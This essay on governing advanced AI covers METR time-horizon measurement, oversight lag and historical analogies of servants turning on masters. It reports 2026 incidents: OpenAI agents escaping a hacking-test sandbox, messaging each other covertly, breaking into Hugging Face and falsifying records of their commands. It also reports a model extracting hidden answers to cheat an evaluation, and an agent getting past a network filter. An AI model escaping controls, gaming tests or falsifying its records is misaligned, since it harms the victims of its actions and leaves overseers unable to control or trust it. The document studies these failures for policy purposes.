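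AI partly meets the condition of having few actors. An agreement on the most capable models would need few participants, though open-weight models would soon catch up with the models it covered. Having few actors also gives each one more power to block an agreement. In the ozone talks, the United States, home of the largest CFC producer, pushed for strong limits. The positions are almost reversed with AI. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Security Council in September to set international safety standards, while the American government opposed a global regulator.

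AI failures are much less visible than plane crashes. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* recounts that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over several days in July, and nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. That attack had a victim who could notice it, but a model that gives thousands of people slightly worse advice might leave no single event to investigate. A developer that finds a dangerous fault during training may be the only party that knows about it. Governments could require companies to report such faults, much as aviation authorities require reports of near misses.

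Giving up a technology is easier when there is a substitute, and this is the condition AI meets least. Consumers lost little when they gave up CFCs, because a refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold. The American decision to abandon biological weapons in 1969 was easier because the country had nuclear ones. Narrow AI systems could replace general ones for some work, such as predicting the shape of a protein. But a company that wants a machine able to do most of what its staff do can't get one without the general ability that worries people.

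AI developers may have less time to learn from accidents than aviation did. The Comet airliner took four years to return to service, and what investigators had learned about metal fatigue still applied. An AI developer replaces its leading model several times in four years, and an explanation of why one model misbehaved may not apply to its successor. Investigators of limited failures could still learn lasting lessons, such as how much access to give an agent. But after an accident that permanently ended human control, nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson. Aviation's method therefore suits AI only as long as accidents stay small, which nobody can guarantee.

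### Conquerors, soldiers and companies

Some people who fear superhuman AI cite the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as precedents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. They argue that a small group with better weapons, information and organisation can take over a far larger society by seizing a few centres of power. Superhuman AI, they say, would have a greater advantage than either Cortés or Pizarro had.

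The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are poor evidence of what intelligence alone can achieve. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. But the alliances make the precedent more worrying, since an AI system that can persuade people to help it would not need to overpower everyone.

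A list of conquests also leaves out the societies that resisted. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and kept their independence from Spain for more than two centuries. Japan escaped colonisation in the nineteenth century partly by adopting Western industry and weapons. Both narrowed the gap by learning from the stronger side. People could not acquire a superhuman AI system's abilities themselves, but they might use other AI systems to defend their interests, if those systems stayed loyal.

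Because people build AI systems and decide when to use them, armies and organisations that turned against their makers, or drifted away from them, are closer parallels than the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. The Ottoman sultans tried to produce loyal soldiers by taking boys from Christian families, converting them to Islam and raising them as the sultan's own slaves, with no other allegiance. These soldiers, the Janissaries, became a political force anyway. In 1622 they killed Sultan Osman II, who was thought to be planning to replace them. They obstructed military reform for generations, until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

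An organization can drift from its founding purpose without anyone rebelling against it. Francis of Assisi founded his order in the early thirteenth century on a vow of radical poverty. Within a few generations his followers had houses and libraries, which the pope nominally owned for them. Each gift had seemed useful for the order's work. An AI system could move just as far from its original purpose if its developer retrains it repeatedly, each time for a sensible reason.

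These histories make the dangers of AI look familiar, but nobody has found a reliable way to create a powerful servant and be sure of its loyalty. Societies have partial remedies. Long-established democracies, for example, rarely suffer military coups, in part because they divide command, pay soldiers regularly and retire generals. These measures rely on soldiers and generals being people, who grow old, want wages and seldom far outmatch the officials supervising them.

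The English East India Company is a more hopeful case, up to a point. It began as a trading firm in 1600, and by 1765 it had its own army and was collecting taxes in Bengal. Parliament started to regulate it in 1773 but didn't replace its rule with the Crown's until 1858, a change that returned power to London and gave none to the Indians who lived under it. Parliament's one useful tool in those 85 years was the company's charter, which expired every two decades. Ministers used the renewals to strip away the company's privileges. A government could also put an expiry date on permission to run an AI system, but this would help only if people could still manage without the system when the permission expired.

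## How far does oversight lag behind capability?

Technology tends to change faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it, a difficulty legal scholars call the pacing problem. Parliament reviewed the East India Company's charter every twenty years, but a legislature that reviewed AI so rarely would find a different technology each time.

Legislating early is hard too, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. By the time people know the harm, businesses and other technologies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now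 call this Collingridge's dilemma. He advised people to stop relying on foresight and to prefer decisions they can easily reverse if they turn out badly.

The time governments have to learn from a mistake with AI depends partly on how fast AI systems improve, which researchers can measure only roughly.

### Measuring a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known measure, METR's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes successfully 50 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Task length is used as a proxy for difficulty. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and the figure doesn't mean that people could leave the system to work alone for two hours.

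METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs, *h* the system's horizon and β a measure of how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon should succeed 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is four hours.

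The curve averages over very uneven performance. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also come with complete instructions and can be scored by computer. METR times people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less.

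### Why the doubling time is uncertain

In January METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from those measurements. The sixth comes from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR. METR corrected a calculation mistake in March, so its current figures differ somewhat from January's.

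| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

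METR calculated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 over a year, while one of 89 days multiplies it by 17.

The starting date explains most of the range, because growth has been faster in recent years. A later start captures that change but leaves fewer models to estimate from, which makes it harder to tell a short burst from a lasting shift. The choice of tasks also matters. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so the estimated growth between them was faster. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Four months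 is a reasonable middle value for the doubling time, and seven months is a cautious one.

### A second yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check. It estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of each model, so harder tests can extend the scale when models master the easier ones. Its trend has been steadier. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

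In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb for converting one measure into the other. Among the models METR had tested, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months. The agreement with METR's middle value is less impressive than it looks, because the rule is derived from the models METR tested and both measures rely on tests that a computer can score.

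Neither measure has units of equal size. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property. Nobody knows whether going from a one-hour horizon to two hours is as big an improvement as going from eight hours to sixteen. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or has stalled, therefore depend partly on the scale used.

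### Eighteen months

A delay of *L* months multiplies the horizon by 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>, where *D* is the doubling time in months. Suppose a governor signs a law in July 2026 and the audits it requires begin in January 2028, as in Illinois. In those 18 months, horizons would grow about 23-fold if they doubled every four months, and about 6-fold if they doubled every seven. A 16-hour horizon at the signing would become roughly nine 40-hour weeks at the faster rate and two and a half at the slower one.

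This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues well beyond the range anyone has measured. A horizon 23 times as long also doesn't make a system 23 times as dangerous. The delay is partly useful, since companies need time to prepare and auditors need training.

How much a delay matters depends on how legislators write the law. If it requires audits of whatever models a company has in 2028, the state loses 18 months of inspections, but the requirement will still make sense. A law that names particular tests or scores is more likely to be out of date before the first audit.

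### When the tests run out

Oversight can lag because audits start late, nobody has a suitable test, outsiders lack information, officials lack expertise, or enforcement is slow.

Tests hard enough for the most capable AI models have been running out quickly. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Making more is laborious, since the surest way to learn how long a task takes a person is to time someone doing it. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would take a month of full-time work.

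The margin of error is therefore wide where the answer matters most. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Specialists also have trouble predicting results. In mid-January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with an estimated horizon half that long, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

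More capable models can also spoil a test by cheating. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts, so an official who wanted a single number would first have had to decide what counted as a failure.

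METR has responded by building harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and the rest of its title describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

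Even a good test takes time to run. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test each model and cannot cover them all. Its public list in August had no time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### What only developers know

Most frontier research happens inside a few companies, which control what outsiders can see of it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

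Later that autumn METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

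Outsiders can't fully check this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, some of what regulators most need to know is unsafe to publish, and they would have to receive it confidentially.

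The redactions matter because the estimate is sensitive to the data behind it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times shortly before. METR's benchmark figure was 1.9, and the difference came from newer models that the public had not seen.

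The information lag can last months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that the models it had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. The public learned of that judgement on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have nearly doubled over that period.

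OpenAI publishes more of its own measurements, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that every AI lab should have to track and report signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Such reports would shorten the information lag, but each lab would still choose what to count.

### Expertise and enforcement

Access does little for officials who can't interpret what they find. METR's researchers are specialists, yet Infobae reports that their understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the 11 weeks. They saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but said they had no confidence in that conclusion. Ordinary inspectors would probably find the same evidence harder to interpret.

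Governments also compete with developers for people who can interpret evidence about AI capabilities. By the time Kwa and colleagues published the first time-horizon paper, at least one of them had moved to Anthropic. The AI tools that researchers use are expensive too. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. An agency that gave one analyst as much help for 250 working days would spend $600,000, far more than it would pay the analyst.

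Enforcement adds further delay, because an agency has to gather evidence, hear the company's side and usually defend its decision in court. In November 2010, the European Commission opened an investigation into how Google treated rival shopping services. It fined Google in June 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024. A comparable case about a particular AI model would almost certainly outlast the model. Legislators sometimes add to the delay. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them.

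Regulators can move faster when the law lets them act first and hold a hearing afterwards, as aviation authorities did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. An agency with the same emergency powers over AI would need the information and expertise to know when to use them.

### A century in a decade

All these delays would matter much more if AI sped up science and technology in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Second World War lasts around seven months. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to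 Khrushchev's ultimatum.

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. In a second version of their thought experiment, the century unfolds at its normal speed, but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments and courts would face the same inventions and crises with a tenth of the usual time to think about them.

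Governments took almost 23 years after Hiroshima to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If events had moved ten times as fast, diplomats would have had to finish in about two years and four months just to match that poor record.

AI advisers could shorten some of the work, for instance by drafting rules or searching through evidence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to help. But a legislature would still need time to decide whether to trust the advice. The thought experiment also depends on a general tenfold acceleration, whereas METR found a roughly twofold one, at a single company and on well-defined tasks.

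### Reasons to expect a smaller gap

AI systems do much worse in everyday work than their time horizons suggest. Naam compared METR's trend with figures Google and OpenAI have published on their internal use of agents. He estimates that the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's results gives horizons 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, but Naam thinks this accounts for a factor of ten at most. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon has grown far more slowly since June than the forecasts implied.

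OpenAI's figures look different at lower rates of success. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. That implies a doubling time of under seven months, in line with METR's range, although OpenAI's staff may have changed the kinds of task they gave to agents. Agents seem to be succeeding at harder work some of the time without becoming dependable at it, and attackers may not need dependable agents as employers do.

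Evidence on the pace of AI research is closer to the threshold. In September, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its research pace. METR's later estimate does not clearly contradict this. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI has added about 0.7, which is less than a doubling. But the uncertainty range extends well above two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra's reading that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

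Analysts also disagree about what caused the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, while economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of it. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. These explanations matter for forecasts because a company can catch up only once and spending cannot rise steeply forever.

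Experts have often expected human-level AI to take decades. Bostrom and colleagues cite two surveys, published in 2016 and 2018, as evidence that most machine-learning researchers thought it would probably arrive by 2050 or 2060. Both surveys predate today's language models. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that in February 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus, a site where anyone can make a forecast, put the first general AI system in mid-2030.

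If the researchers in the surveys are right, governments have time to build expertise and revise their first attempts at oversight. Forecasts of AI progress can go out of date quickly, though, as Cotra's did. A system could also be good enough at hacking or AI research to need oversight long before it could replace a lawyer or a hospital manager.

Finally, much existing law already covers AI. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded him damages under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unauthorised access to computers also apply whatever tool the offender uses. A duty to take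 reasonable care becomes more demanding as better precautions become available.

General laws therefore almost eliminate the legislative delay for many familiar harms, but they do much less to reduce the lags in information and expertise. Moffatt knew that he had lost money and who had misled him, and he had kept a screenshot of what the chatbot said. Someone harmed by a fault that a developer discovered during training and never disclosed would have no such evidence.

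## How did institutions respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

For about a week in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, knew that an AI agent had broken into its systems but not whose agent it was. The attack came from OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.

### Who noticed, and when

The dates up to 21 July come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference to piece together how the company discovered its own role.

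| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off; staff trace it to a test of hacking ability and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload an internal server, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
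| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks |
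| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs |
| 9 September | A US senator opens an inquiry |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before Hugging Face did. An alarm went off on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and the people on call correctly identified its source. They let the test continue, and OpenAI intervened only after the agents had put a server out of action. It then fixed the weakness the agents had used and resumed testing two days later.

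The people who could judge the importance of the agents' behaviour had not seen it. OpenAI admits in its report that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know the agents had found a way to leave messages for one another. On 16 July, according to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed passwords, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

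OpenAI says it did not know about the incident for nine of the ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. If that is right, the delay raises more doubt about its monitoring than about its honesty, though readers could take the headline to mean that the company withheld what it knew.

The agents got this far without superhuman ability, which shows that oversight can fail long before AI reaches that level. They were numerous and persistent, and they benefited from ordinary mistakes, such as a password that many of the test environments shared. They also set off an alarm and crashed a server. A superhuman system might do neither, so the incident can't show whether better monitoring would contain one.

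### Investigating a company from inside

OpenAI released details slowly. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, and that other AI executives were demanding more information. Hugging Face published a full technical reconstruction on 27 July, and OpenAI added a short update the next day. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two in an article titled *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

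Reporting quickly also led to mistakes. Hugging Face later had to correct how long the attack had lasted, how it had described the datasets involved and what it had said about the role of third parties, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A law requiring companies to report incidents within days would have to allow for first reports that turn out to be partly wrong.

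OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, three researchers spent six days at the company, and METR took no payment. They found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

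OpenAI said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the agents had broken in to get the solutions to their test. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring system worked. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that were studying the scorer.

Investigators of an AI incident depend heavily on records of what the agents did. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had made it look in places as if they had run different commands. METR described the falsification as small in scale, but even investigators with full access to a company's records might not get a complete account.

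The researchers' access was far from complete. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July, which left out both the 27 June warning and the decision to resume testing. The researchers could not question the unreleased model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it as a precaution. They also did not examine how OpenAI had handled its own investigation, so the best evidence about who knew what, and when, still comes from the company.

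### Breaches that took longer to surface

Hugging Face caught its intruder within days because it was monitoring its own systems. Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, so a breach may have gone undisclosed for three months or more. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

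The Australian government learned in September of a June incident involving access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The delay of about three months was roughly ten times as long as the delay between the start of the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's disclosure. A government that learns of an incident this late can still punish someone or change a rule, but it can no longer limit the damage as it happens.

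### Inquiries and existing law

The first formal inquiry in the US Senate began 60 days after the intrusion. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI's chief executive a letter with 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He called it "reckless" for the company to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour.

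METR's review could not support that charge, because it did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's report supports the charge somewhat, since it records the advice on 27 June to let the test run. But it also describes staff taking the server offline and fixing the fault they had found. Whether the staff acted recklessly depends on what they understood at the time, and Hawley would need internal messages and interviews to find out.

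Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. He would have had little reason to ask if the agencies had already been receiving that information routinely. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both senators it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. According to the same article, Congress had done little to follow up a bipartisan 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards for it.

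The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has stronger powers to demand documents. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, though the incident may have given investigators more to ask about.

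Existing law covers an intrusion like this one, but it is hard to apply. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. American law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In the case of Robert Morris's worm, an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. OpenAI meant its agents to attack targets inside a test, so a prosecutor would have trouble showing that anyone at the company intended them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

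Negligence law fits better, because a company can be liable for failing to take reasonable care even if it intended no harm. Hugging Face could argue that after 27 June OpenAI should have foreseen that its agents might get out. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and the two companies worked together on the investigation. Cooperation probably helped both of them, but courts can decide what care a developer owes to strangers only if someone sues, and they can't if victims settle privately.

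The published reports may still matter in a later case, because a developer whose agents escape in 2027 could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen such an escape.

### Pauses that companies chose

The companies themselves took the most forceful steps. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

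On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, according to the Press Trust of India, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

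These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety. In a later statement on standards for superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that the company was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt that voluntary pauses will last, because a company that pauses alone loses more ground to its rivals the longer it stops.

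OpenAI also decided for itself what to stop and what would count as fixed. By contrast, after regulators grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing needed their permission before airlines could fly it again. By early December Zvi Mowshowitz was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so OpenAI had released a new flagship at most about two months after the planned release. That might have been enough time to correct the fault, but no public authority had to agree that it was.

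### A warning about encryption

In June, intelligence and security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. In September, the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that governments were "buying time" for their systems to become more secure. According to CyberScoop, he added that anyone who fell behind in this race would find it much harder to catch up.

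Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but if they are big enough, ordinary computers would take impossibly long to recover them from the product. The widely used RSA system relies on this difficulty. A large quantum computer could recover the primes quickly, so in 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, published replacements based on different problems, known as post-quantum cryptography.

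On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the replacements. Outside cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. It also issued a joint statement with two other agencies. In the text that the NSA published, the agencies confirmed that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

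In a separate announcement, the NSA described a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two descriptions are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but they left even specialists unsure how worried to be. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators to remove several encryption methods without saying that anyone had weakened them. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

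The companies did not explain more until 5 December, when OpenAI and Anthropic said a little more in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards. By then the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a US official reassured people that they did not have to hoard food.

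The companies had a good reason to be vague, since a precise description might help an attacker. But this left outsiders unable to judge how serious the weaknesses were, and the government reached its own assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, appealed to the companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in a voluntary White House accord in September. The government relied on the companies to report what they found, and in this case they did.

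The joint statement calls today's leading models "Super Intelligence". A single exceptional ability, such as finding flaws in cryptography, doesn't make a system superhuman, but it can be enough to create a national security problem.

Governments already had replacements for the weakened methods, because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, but they lacked time to install them. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change. The most important systems had earlier deadlines of 2030 for the keys that protect data and 2031 for digital signatures. Officials had set those dates before the companies' discoveries became public.

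Upgrading also can't protect information that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the upgrade will take and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Some of the data will be exposed too soon if

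*x* + *y* > *z*.

If a medical record must stay private for 20 years and its system switches to new encryption at the end of 2030, the old encryption would have to remain secure until the end of 2050.

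## Would existing checks on power hold?

The people who investigated the AI incidents of 2026 were often late and short of information, but they could understand the evidence once they had it, and OpenAI's staff could still stop the company's agents. Courts, elections and parliaments similarly depend on people being able to judge what rulers do, and on rulers needing other people to carry out their orders. Advanced AI could weaken both conditions.

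### How superintelligence would strain politics

Bostrom and colleagues look for changes in priorities that people of any political outlook should make in response to superintelligence. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives each outlook an arrow showing which way its policies should shift.

Suppose a country became so rich that 0.1 per cent of its national income could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Someone who cares only slightly about poverty abroad might see no point in giving that share today, but should want the country to give it then. Bostrom and colleagues recommend such a shift in policy only if it would still be desirable when everyone made it. If superintelligence gave two rivals stronger reasons to attack each other, both would have reason to shift their policies in the same direction, but nobody would want the result.

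Novelty, pace and the undermining of norms would all make political decisions harder. Assumptions built into institutions and habits may stop applying, so officials would have to reason from first principles. They would also need enough technical knowledge to follow the arguments of the experts they choose between. Decisive events might unfold faster than governments can ratify a treaty. Governments would then have to either slow AI down or be able to amend constitutions quickly and impose worldwide rules.

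The power to do those things quickly is dangerous in itself. Many constitutions are deliberately hard to amend, so that a government cannot remove its own limits in a crisis. Bostrom and colleagues say that avoiding a catastrophe might require intensive global surveillance or a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. They recommend this only if disaster would otherwise follow, but somebody would have to make that judgment, probably in a hurry.

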